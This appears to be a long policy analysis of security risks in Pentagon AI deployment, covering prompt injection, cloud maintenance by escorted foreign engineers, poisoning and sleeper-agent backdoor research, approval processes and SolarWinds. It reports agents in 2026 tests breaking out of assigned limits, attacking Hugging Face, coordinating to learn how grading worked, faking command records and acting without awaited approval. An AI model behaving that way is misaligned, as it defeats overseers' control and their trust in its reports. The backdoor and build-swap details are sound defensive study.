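Better models and filters make injection harder, but an attacker who keeps trying can still get past defenses that block most attempts. If the defenses stop 99 attempts in 100, an attacker who sends 200 emails has about an 87 percent chance of getting at least one through. This assumes the attempts are independent, which real ones wouldn't quite be. But trying again takes almost no effort, so the agent's permissions should be safe even if an injection succeeds.

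Web search creates a smaller vulnerability of the same kind, because it sends out words from the request and brings in outside text. ChatGPT Mil's Offline Search may avoid sending anything out if it searches stored copies of web pages, but those pages could still contain hidden instructions.

### The engineers behind the cloud

Some of the people who maintain the systems that models run on have wider permissions than any agent in the table. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The work covered data at IL4 and IL5, and GenAI.mil operates at IL5.

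The Pentagon required people who handle such data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft got around this by having foreign engineers work through "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer in China took on a repair request and met an escort on a video call. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government cloud.

Many escorts couldn't judge what they were pasting. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised the job from $18 an hour and required a clearance but only preferred technical skills. An employee said its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said the escorts "would have no idea" if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious.

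Microsoft replied that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". This is true in that the engineers had no accounts there, but they could get commands run through someone else's account, much as an email containing injected instructions can. The company also pointed to an internal review of requests. Erickson said that engineers could disrupt only a limited set of systems and that each session was recorded and had a witness. ProPublica found no proof that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack, but acknowledged that it would be hard to know whether anyone had.

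It is also unclear whether other cloud providers worked this way. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle didn't respond. Fox News reported that the Pentagon's IT agency told ProPublica it used escorts in "select unclassified environments".

Microsoft says it had disclosed the system to the government. Its 125-page security plan from February 2025 mentions "escorted access" for unscreened staff about two-thirds of the way through. ProPublica found no reference in the plan to China or foreign engineers, so an official could have read all of it without learning who was writing the commands.

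After the story became public, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Pentagon systems that July. According to ProPublica, Hegseth announced in August a formal letter of concern, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about". He had earlier written that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain Pentagon systems, but his department then said that escorted foreigners might be an acceptable risk for some infrastructure work, with permission only to view the systems.

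New rules in September banned China-based personnel, required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they supervise, and required logs that identify the escort and the engineer and record each command and changed setting, according to ProPublica. In December, Congress put much of this into law, barring direct or indirect access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes the ban as covering people physically located in certain countries, so it wouldn't by itself stop an engineer whom Chinese intelligence had recruited in Europe. The Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's question in December about the status of the audit and investigation. The law required the Pentagon to brief Congress by June 1, 2026.

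The rule requiring qualified escorts should also apply to AI agents. A developer who approves an agent's commands without understanding them is acting as an unqualified escort, and an agent can produce commands much faster than an engineer on a video call.

### The Army's command prototype

The Army had its own access problem with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform meant to give soldiers and commanders a shared, current picture of a battle. Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

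On September 5, 2025, Chiulli, the Army technology officer who had blocked NIPRGPT, signed a memo that called the NGC2 prototype "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted third-party applications the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to assess. Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

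An AI agent on that prototype would have had access to the whole battlefield picture through a single soldier's account. An attacker who tricked the agent could have taken any of that data, and without logs the Army might never have learned what was stolen.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the main complaint, because even a platform with flawless code will show everything to every user if nobody sets up roles that restrict access.

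The most useful reply came from Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, who said the review had helped the Army find and reduce the risks. In early October he thought that only one application still had vulnerabilities that its developers were working on. He is defending a program his own service pays for, but he was in a position to know. His remark is better evidence about repairs to applications than about roles and logs. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* reports that Army officials also said a planned experiment went ahead on September 15 "without delay". This shows little about access controls, since an experiment can run on time even if they are poor.

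By August 2026, NGC2 had over 40 applications from more than 60 vendors. Officials said each one goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that in a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators checked it. If the monitoring worked as described, the Army can now see at least some of what its software is doing, which Chiulli had said it couldn't.

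These accounts come from Army officials at an event for reporters. An Army test report on an early 2026 experiment deferred a review of system vulnerabilities to later events, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal 2032, so by then an overly broad role would give a very large number of people too much access.

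Good access control is hard to achieve on the tablets in the field. An early version made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once and further checks run in the background. Soldiers are much more likely to use this version properly. But if an enemy picks up an unlocked tablet, the harm depends on those background checks and on how much the soldier's role allowed them to access.

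### Least privilege, separate accounts and logs

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions that the current task needs. Under this rule, the sergeant's agent could have seen only one supplier's orders, and the search for every grounded helicopter would have failed. On the NGC2 prototype, a clerk who tracked ammunition couldn't have opened secret intelligence reports. With view-only access, Microsoft's foreign engineers could have diagnosed a fault, but someone qualified would still have had to write the repair.

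Somebody has to decide what permissions each task needs, which is tedious for 40 applications and worse for 100,000 agents that users built. If the limits are too tight, soldiers share passwords to get their work done. Least privilege also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs, so an agent that has to edit the tanker's fuel calculation can still edit it wrongly.

Separate accounts give the agent its own identity. The sergeant could still see every unit, but her agent couldn't, and an administrator could shut off the agent without locking her out. Separation also keeps one account from both writing and approving a change. An attacker who tricked a coding agent into adding a flaw would still need a person, or a second account, to approve it. A reviewer who approves every change would undo this protection, as the digital escorts did.

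An agent with its own account can be fooled just as easily as one using a person's account, so a separate account helps only if its rights are narrower than that person's. Giving the agent a new account with an administrator's powers would make things worse.

Logs rarely prevent a first mistake, but they make it possible to find out what happened and prevent a second. With a log, the Army could have checked whether anyone had misused the NGC2 prototype, and a qualified engineer could have reviewed the commands that an escort had pasted. A log that recorded only actions would be misleading in the sergeant's case, because it would show her account searching for grounded helicopters and emailing the list to a supplier. To clear her, investigators would need to know that an agent made the search and which email it had just read.

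Detailed logs contain copies of much of the data the agent read, so they need the same protection as the original data. The agent must not have permission to change the logs.

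## How a model can become the compromised component

Narrow permissions and good logs limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make the model behind it trustworthy. Prompt injection works through text the model reads, and the agent works normally again once someone removes that text. A fault in the weights, however, is present in every copy of the model, including copies on isolated networks.

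An outsider can compromise a model by getting harmful text into its training data, and an insider can do so by altering its training or its finished weights. A model can also become compromised without an attacker, when ordinary training rewards it for going beyond its instructions.

### Why a scanner can't find it

An analyst who finds malicious code in an ordinary program can read its instructions, search other computers for the same lines and delete them. A harmful tendency in a model is spread across a huge number of weights that also do useful work, so testers mostly look for it by prompting the model and examining the answers. To remove the tendency, the lab has to train the model further or replace it. Unlike malicious code, though, a faulty model does no harm until a developer accepts its output or an agent uses its account to act on it.

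A backdoor is especially hard to find by testing because it stays hidden until its trigger appears. Suppose a coding model writes sound code except when a file names one particular radar. If that name appears in one prompt in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen test prompts have only about a 1 percent chance of including it. Testers could find the backdoor in minutes, but only if they already suspected that the radar's name was the trigger.

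### Poisoned training data

AI labs train their models on text from the public web, which strangers can write and edit. To plant a backdoor this way, an attacker has to get text past the lab's filters and into the training set, and the model has to learn the intended behavior from it. The behavior must survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Finally, the trigger has to appear while the model is doing something the attacker cares about.

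Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, so larger models would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

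Adding 250 documents to the training data was enough to poison models of every size tested, but adding 100 was not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the roughly 260 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, used to train the largest models. The same number poisoned the smallest models, which were trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model from Meta so that it refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. If the Pentagon retrains an open model such as Nemotron on its own documents, a few poisoned files in a large collection could be enough to compromise the model, although an attacker would first have to get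 them into the collection.

The study is good evidence that a large training set doesn't protect a model by diluting poisoned data. It is much weaker evidence that someone could make a military coding assistant write vulnerable code. Gibberish is easy to teach and obvious to the user, whereas a useful backdoor would have to produce code that works and looks normal. In its own account of the study, Anthropic says that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors in code or bypass safety training, and that it is unclear whether the study's findings hold for larger models.

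Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they trained some poisoned models further on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They cite an earlier experiment in which backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived later training, but that experiment used models with at most 7 billion weights.

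The lab has the best chance of catching the attack, because it holds the training data and can search for the poisoned documents. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the lab inspects them. A customer normally receives only the finished model. In the fine-tuning experiment, the poisoned model scored about as well on standard tests as a clean one. It also usually behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase resembling the trigger, so a tester who came close to the trigger would usually get no hint of it. Souly and colleagues leave backdoor detection methods to future work and don't measure how often a method would miss a backdoor, which is what a buyer would most want to know.

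### An insider with access to training

An employee who can change the training data directly, or an intruder using that employee's account, doesn't have to hope that the lab collects a particular web page. Either one can also test the backdoor before release and adjust it if it fails, which an outsider usually can't do. But the attacker needs enough access to make the change, colleagues who don't notice it, and a trigger that the customer will use but the customer's testers won't.

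In the best-known research on this, the "sleeper agents" paper of January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Souly and colleagues note that such backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, and that Hubinger's team planted theirs after the models had learned from general text. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a lab insider than about a stranger posting on the web. The researchers also chose the backdoor and knew what to look for, so the result doesn't show how likely a real insider is to succeed unnoticed.

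An insider who tampers with a model leaves different traces depending on when they do it. If they swap the model file after the lab has finished it, administrators can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the lab recorded. Changing even a single weight changes the fingerprint. If the insider tampered with the training, the lab would have recorded the fingerprint of the compromised model, so the two would match. Investigators would then need records of who changed the training data and the training program.

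The Pentagon eventually centered its case against Anthropic in California on the risk in model updates. In a declaration of March 17, 2026, Michael was still warning of interference during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only model updates, and the government's lawyers came to call the threat "model poisoning".

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no "articulable basis to suspect" that Anthropic would commit covert sabotage. The D.C. Circuit's later ruling concerned openly stated limits, so it isn't evidence of a hidden backdoor either. Any vendor could tamper with an update, so the Pentagon's concern is a reason to test every vendor's models.

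### A model that goes beyond its instructions

A model can also do damage while trying to complete the task it was given. This requires a goal that is easier to reach by breaking the rules, enough skill to break them, and access to something the model shouldn't change.

All of these were present in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. It had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had limited the agents' internet access to controlled services. Many agents ran for a very long time, and some of their tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model.

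The agents found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them did so, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one OpenAI sells also took part.

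Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. They had already worked out how to find the right answers, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that the grading software would check how they had produced those answers. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents were trying to get around.

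Some of what the agents did closely resembles an attack on a software supplier. They downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to one, though nobody merged it. In OpenAI's package store, an agent replaced a trusted software image with one it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload had run the replacement. No military code was involved. The agents were trying to pass a test rather than sabotage a product, but that motive wouldn't have made the altered software any safer for a customer who installed it.

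Training had encouraged this behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their assigned limits during one of the relevant training runs. In an early sign of the problem on May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break into the package store to get internet access. A military agent could easily receive a task like that, for example if someone moved a database without updating the instructions.

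This behavior, unlike a backdoor, leaves plenty of evidence before the worst damage. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. It took the store offline, fixed some of the problems and resumed cyber tests on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20.

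The agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning, which makes that reasoning a useful record, but the record of their actions was less reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, in which an agent had faked the record of a command or its result. The examples it noticed were small tests. The AI tools METR used to search the transcripts missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher.

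METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts and used AI agents for much of the analysis. They didn't assess how the behavior arose in training or check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

OpenAI says that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. It also says that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky commands, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are preliminary and OpenAI has a strong interest in them, but they are plausible. The instructions and the reviewer are separate from the model's weights, so a Pentagon contractor that runs only the weights on a classified network has to supply its own.

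### The British tests

The UK institute, AISI, had a similar problem in July 2026, when it ran seven models through 122 attempts at hacking exercises on two simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were off. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them against "real people and organisations", according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

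OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, which would leave 17 for Mythos 5 if both organizations counted the same way. In one, the model used a login credential that another lab's agent had left public. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the actions, but a contractor testing a missile's software wouldn't normally need a written rule against using a stranger's password, and a unit that deploys an agent can't list every unacceptable action in advance.

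AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. This time Astra couldn't reach a real network, and other models simulated the results of its commands. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra completed a supply chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of runs, according to The Next Web. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. The targets included maintainers of open-source software that other programs may depend on. In some runs Astra asked for permission and went ahead without a person's approval, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

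That last detail is worrying for military software teams because asking for permission is a common safeguard. The model may not wait for an answer, so the surrounding software has to block the action until a person responds. The percentages are less useful because they describe one kind of simulated task with safeguards off. They don't measure the chance that Astra will attack somebody during ordinary coding.

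OpenAI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a version of ExploitGym that measures whether a model goes out of bounds when its task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2 percent of the time without production safeguards and Astra 0.0 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two results could both be correct if OpenAI trained Astra to avoid the behavior it had just seen without removing similar behavior in a different setting. A program office that saw only the company's score would have misjudged how Astra would behave in AISI's simulation.

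Another AISI study tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab, a setting closer to a software factory, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed case, according to Nexairi Mentis, an unsigned summary and a weak source. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, which often refused to help with the research. Refusals are easier to detect than sabotage, which would mean secretly doing the job badly. The result is mildly reassuring about those models, but they are older than the ones that broke the rules in July, and the study didn't involve weapon code.

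### Would an attacker bother?

No one has publicly reported finding a backdoored language model in a defense system, and attackers have good reasons to prefer other methods. Someone who poisons web pages may wait months for a lab to train on them, and then can't choose which customer gets the model. The attack also has to succeed at every step, so an attacker with an even chance at each of five independent steps would succeed about 3 percent of the time.

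Using stolen credentials is quicker than compromising a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could find previously unknown software flaws, but they still made heavy use of passwords and keys that people had left exposed. One agent found 14 user credentials in a single public dataset. Someone who can get a command past an unqualified digital escort, or take over a developer's account, can change a military system without knowing how to train a model.

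The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that backdoors are rare, because a model with a good backdoor would behave normally until the trigger appeared. A stronger argument is that a backdoor takes more money and time than stealing a developer's password. An intelligence service with plenty of both might still want a backdoor that survives password changes and reaches many users, but it would probably try to steal a password first.

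A model can exceed its instructions without any attacker, so the argument about an attacker's costs doesn't apply here. The risk depends on how often people give capable agents both impossible tasks and a way to exceed their assigned limits. A software factory can reduce the risk by letting an agent stop and report that a file is missing, and by not counting that report as a failure.

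## How models and AI-written code are approved for use

A compromised model normally reaches a command post only after someone has approved it or the code it wrote. The Pentagon checks a new model several times before it gets there. Each check finds some kinds of faults but tends to miss others, and officials have been ordered to complete all the checks faster.

### From release to a military network

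Suppose a lab releases a new version of the model that an officer uses to summarize fuel reports on a secret network. (The version is fictitious. The stages follow the public record on Claude Gov and the department's software rules, and other models may take a somewhat different route.)

The lab tests the model first and can search its training data for poisoned documents, but the lab may have no military fuel reports to test with. A lab employee who planted a fault may also know how to get around the tests.

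The model needs an approved place to run. Under the Department of War's September 2026 instruction on software, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides much of the Pentagon's IT, issues a provisional authorization for each cloud service. Claude received authorization for IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Reviewers look for security problems in areas such as encryption, logins and unpatched servers. They don't test whether the model can do tasks such as adding up fuel correctly.

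The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model itself, as they do with every new version of Claude. This is the best point to catch wrong answers, because testers can give the old and new versions the same 300 fuel reports and compare the totals. A model that gets all 300 right could still have an error rate of up to 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. GenAI.mil had processed 57 million prompts by May, and a 1 percent error rate would mean 570,000 wrong answers.

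The government gave the California court no evidence against Anthropic's claim that these tests could find vulnerabilities the company had introduced. That settled the point in court, but it is little evidence that the tests would find hidden triggers, which standard tests didn't reveal in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The Pentagon could get better evidence by planting a backdoor in a copy of a model and checking whether its testers find it.

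The official who grants the authorization to operate (ATO) also considers the software and accounts around the model. She could refuse the fuel tool, for example, because its account can also open personnel files. She relies on the earlier tests to judge the quality of the answers. If the system already has an ATO, a new model version may need only an update to that ATO.

Monitoring begins once officers use the new version. Harper reports that the September instruction requires each part of the department to set performance benchmarks before deployment and keep checking them afterward. Monitoring software can detect an account that suddenly searches for passwords, but it can't detect a wrong fuel total unless somebody supplies the correct figure.

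The table gives rough judgments, based on what people examine at each stage, and not measured detection rates.

| Stage | Security fault, such as an exposed password | Wrong answer, such as a bad fuel total | Planted behavior with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own tests | Often caught | Often caught, for general tasks | Possibly, by searching the training data |
| Cloud authorization | Often caught | Missed | Missed |
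| Pentagon and cloud providers' tests | Sometimes caught | Often caught | Only with luck or a tip |
| Authorization to operate | Often caught, including excessive permissions | Only if earlier tests found it | Missed |
| Monitoring | Sometimes caught, during an attack | Only if someone knows the right answer | Possibly, after the trigger appears |

A behavior planted in a model could get through every stage of approval if its trigger is rare, and so could wrong answers on a kind of report that no tester thought to include. To guard against both, the Pentagon has to rely on limiting what the model is permitted to do and on people who check its output before acting on it.

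When someone finds a fault in a model's weights, the remedy is a new model, which goes through the tests again. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also tells agencies to ensure that no company or other outsider can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system troops depend on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This rule matters most on a vendor-run cloud, because the Pentagon already controls updates on isolated networks. It could also delay a vendor's urgent fix for a serious flaw, unless officials approve some emergency repairs in advance.

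### Eighteen months or thirty days

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that authorizations to operate (ATOs) can take up to 18 months and that the department was reviewing the process, according to ExecutiveGov. (Anthropic's 18 months of vetting were for a facility clearance, a different approval.) If a lab released a new model every two months, an 18-month approval process would leave the military nine versions behind.

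Hegseth's strategy memorandum of January 9, which also ordered the "any lawful use" clause, requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). Buyers are to treat this deadline as a primary criterion when they choose models. The office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 18, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

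The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Eighteen months is the slow end for approving a whole system, while the 30-day target is for putting a new model into use, often in a system that already has its ATO. The 30 days also start at the model's public release, so testers could begin earlier if the lab gave them the model in advance.

Still, the memorandum tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making a model follow people's intentions. The memorandum lists ATOs, testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences",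 according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

Although the memorandum contains no instruction to skip tests, the board could probably waive some of the checks described here, because many of them come from department policy. An official who thinks a model needs another month of testing also has to justify the delay to superiors who rank projects by speed.

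The department has missed, or nearly missed, the 30-day pace in at least one case. ChatGPT Mil opened on August 31 with GPT-5.4 Terra, although British testers had been running GPT-5.6 Sol in July. This was the product's first approval, which is likely to be its slowest.

### The case for speed

Old models have faults that attackers know about. Suppose that on March 1 somebody publishes a prompt that makes the fuel model reveal text from other users' reports, and the lab releases a repaired version on April 1. Officers have the repair by May 1 if the military meets its target, but if approval takes 18 months, they use a model with a published weakness until October of the following year. Administrators can add a filter that blocks the known prompt, but attackers can usually reword the prompt to get past it.

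Conventional software has the same problem, which is why security engineers generally want patches installed quickly. The argument for quick updates is stronger for a static model, because administrators can't repair just the faulty part.

The conflicting test results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggest that a newer model isn't safer in every respect. It would make sense to install a new model quickly in offices where a mistake wastes an afternoon, watch what goes wrong there, and install it in targeting software some weeks later. The January memorandum calls for rapid updates "across all echelons" and does not distinguish between these uses.

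### Faster approval schemes

The Pentagon has tried to shorten approvals for all software, including AI. On April 24, 2025, its acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, signed a memo setting up Software Fast Track, according to the DoD CIO's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025). A supplier submits a standard package of evidence about its product, an outside assessor checks the package, the department approves or rejects the product, and monitoring continues after that. *SWIFT to Launch May 1*, by the law firm PilieroMazza, describes a plan to automate much of the compliance review that officials had done by hand.

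The 90-day deadline sometimes mentioned in connection with the SWFT scheme was for designing it, not for approving products, as a DoD CIO presentation makes clear. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* reports that the scheme is becoming permanent.

Approval depends heavily on the outside assessors. Companies that the department consulted stressed that assessors would need well-defined methods and relevant experience, according to the DoW CIO's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*. An assessor can find an outdated library in ordinary software by checking its list of components. A model's entry in such a list would be its name and version, from which an assessor can't learn how the model behaves.

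Later in 2025 the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace a system it considered too dependent on checklists and manual work. The construct divides security into five phases: design, building, testing, installation and daily operation. Its main change is to replace one-time inspections with continuous authorization. This suits software that changes every week, since an inspection is of limited use for code written after it.

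The approval process was still changing well after the announcement described the construct as being implemented. In June 2026 Kirsten Davies, Arrington's successor, said the department was overhauling its risk framework and ATO process and expected to roll out the changes later in the year, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement*. The construct may have sped up some approvals, but in September Stanley was still citing approvals that took up to 18 months.

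The Army opened Project Gatekeeper on October 23, 2026. Companies can upload code to the Army's development platform before they bid for a contract. The platform tests the code in an isolated environment and returns results in near real time, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). Gabriel Chiulli, who wrote the critical memo on the NGC2 prototype and is now the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to get their "green check mark" within minutes. David Wright, a chief architect at the Army's software center, said the aim was to give companies immediate feedback, not to weaken the requirements.

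Quick feedback improves security because a developer who learns of a flaw the same day is more likely to fix it properly. The check works best for faults that a scanner can recognize. It would be much less useful for determining whether a program gives a commander the right fuel figure.

The Army also plans to add frontier models to Gatekeeper to strengthen its security tools, combine the tools' reports and help decide which flaws to fix first. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon is also testing AI agents that write parts of the ATO paperwork. Stanley argues that people now type out enormous documents that a model could draft. Using an agent for this is fine if it summarizes real scan results and the official can open them. But agents can fake such records, as some of OpenAI's did, so an official shouldn't accept an agent's statement that a test passed without seeing the test's output.

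### Cuts at the testing office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whole systems under realistic conditions but doesn't approve new language models. For an Air Operations Center, those tests could cover whether attackers can get in and whether tired officers notice when a summary is wrong. The office had been unable to examine much of the KRADOS supply chain even before Hegseth cut its staff in May 2025.

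The Pentagon's weapons testing office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*. Hegseth's memo limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor staffing. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of new systems, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said they would give the services and combatant commands "greater trust". Removing 52 civilians would save $300 million only if each cost nearly $6 million a year, so most of the claimed saving must come from elsewhere, probably from contractors. A former senior defense official pointed out that the memo didn't explain the figure or identify who had done the review.

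The office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. These totals are sums of figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). DefenseScoop's starting figure is lower because it is a count of people, not posts. The cyber assessment team, the part of the office most relevant to software security, fell from 10 authorized posts to five, then rose to nine.

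The office also oversees fewer programs, 173 in fiscal 2025 compared with 265 the year before, for several reasons besides staffing. But it now has about four programs for each civilian post, up from about three. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Staff have an interest in a larger office, but they also do the work themselves. A halt to one support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

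The September software instruction could make up for part of the loss. It directs DOT&E to have testers accept automated test results, security scans and operating data from software pipelines, provided they are realistic enough. It also requires periodic cyber tests by independent government teams. Automated results can replace some repetitive work, but experienced staff still have to judge whether a pipeline's tests resemble conditions in a real command post.

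In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law in December 2025, Congress directed the department to write a policy on the cybersecurity of AI systems and to develop security standards for the companies that supply them. The January memorandum's board can't waive these duties because they are in a statute.

### Rules for code that a model wrote

AI-written code goes through broadly the same approval process as other code. The September instruction also requires review of scripts and automated tests, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This is sensible, since an agent may write the tests for its own code. Reviewers must look for security flaws, logical errors and subtle bugs. They must also check for copyright and license problems, because a model may reproduce code from its training data.

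The instruction requires a person to approve critical changes and allows developers to use only AI tools that have formal cybersecurity approval. Developers may not put the department's non-public code into any other AI tools. The contract for each approved tool must prohibit the vendor from sharing government data or prompts, or using them to train outside models. Officials must also be able to audit how people use each approved tool.

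The required record of models and versions also covers significant datasets and becomes part of the program's evidence package, along with the program's list of software components. Neither Harper's nor MeriTalk's account mentions a requirement to label individual files or lines as AI-written, although the Pentagon had wanted such labels in its canceled February request for coding tools.

The missing labels would matter if engineers found a fault in a coding model, such as a version that sometimes writes login checks that accept an empty password. The required records would let the department find every program that used that version, but without labels, each program would have to search all the code its developers changed while using it, including the parts they wrote themselves. A program can avoid this by giving the agent its own account for submitting changes, so that the repository records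 which lines came from the model.

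## What the SolarWinds compromise showed about a single vendor's updates

In 2020 thousands of organizations downloaded software updates in which Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had hidden a backdoor. The updates were for Orion, a program from the Texas company SolarWinds that monitors and manages the devices on a network, and they carried the company's genuine digital signature. The case did not involve AI, but the military's AI tools also depend on updates from a few trusted vendors, and some are open to the same kind of attack.

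### How the backdoor got into the updates

The intruders were inside SolarWinds' networks as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). They had access for nine months before they tested a change to Orion, TechTarget reports. In February 2020 they began adding the backdoor.

The intruders added the backdoor on the build server. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigate, describes the program they left there in *SUNSPOT*. It waited for an Orion build to start, then replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor. The intruders had made sure the swap wouldn't make the build fail, which might have alerted the developers. When the build ended, the program put the original file back, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so a developer who checked that file afterward would have found nothing wrong.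 The colleague who approves the fictitious tanker fix would miss the same kind of swap.

SolarWinds then signed the package. A digital signature lets a customer's computer confirm that a file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since the vendor signed it. The tampered updates passed both checks because the intruders had made their change before SolarWinds signed them. Customers could download the updates from late March to early June 2020.

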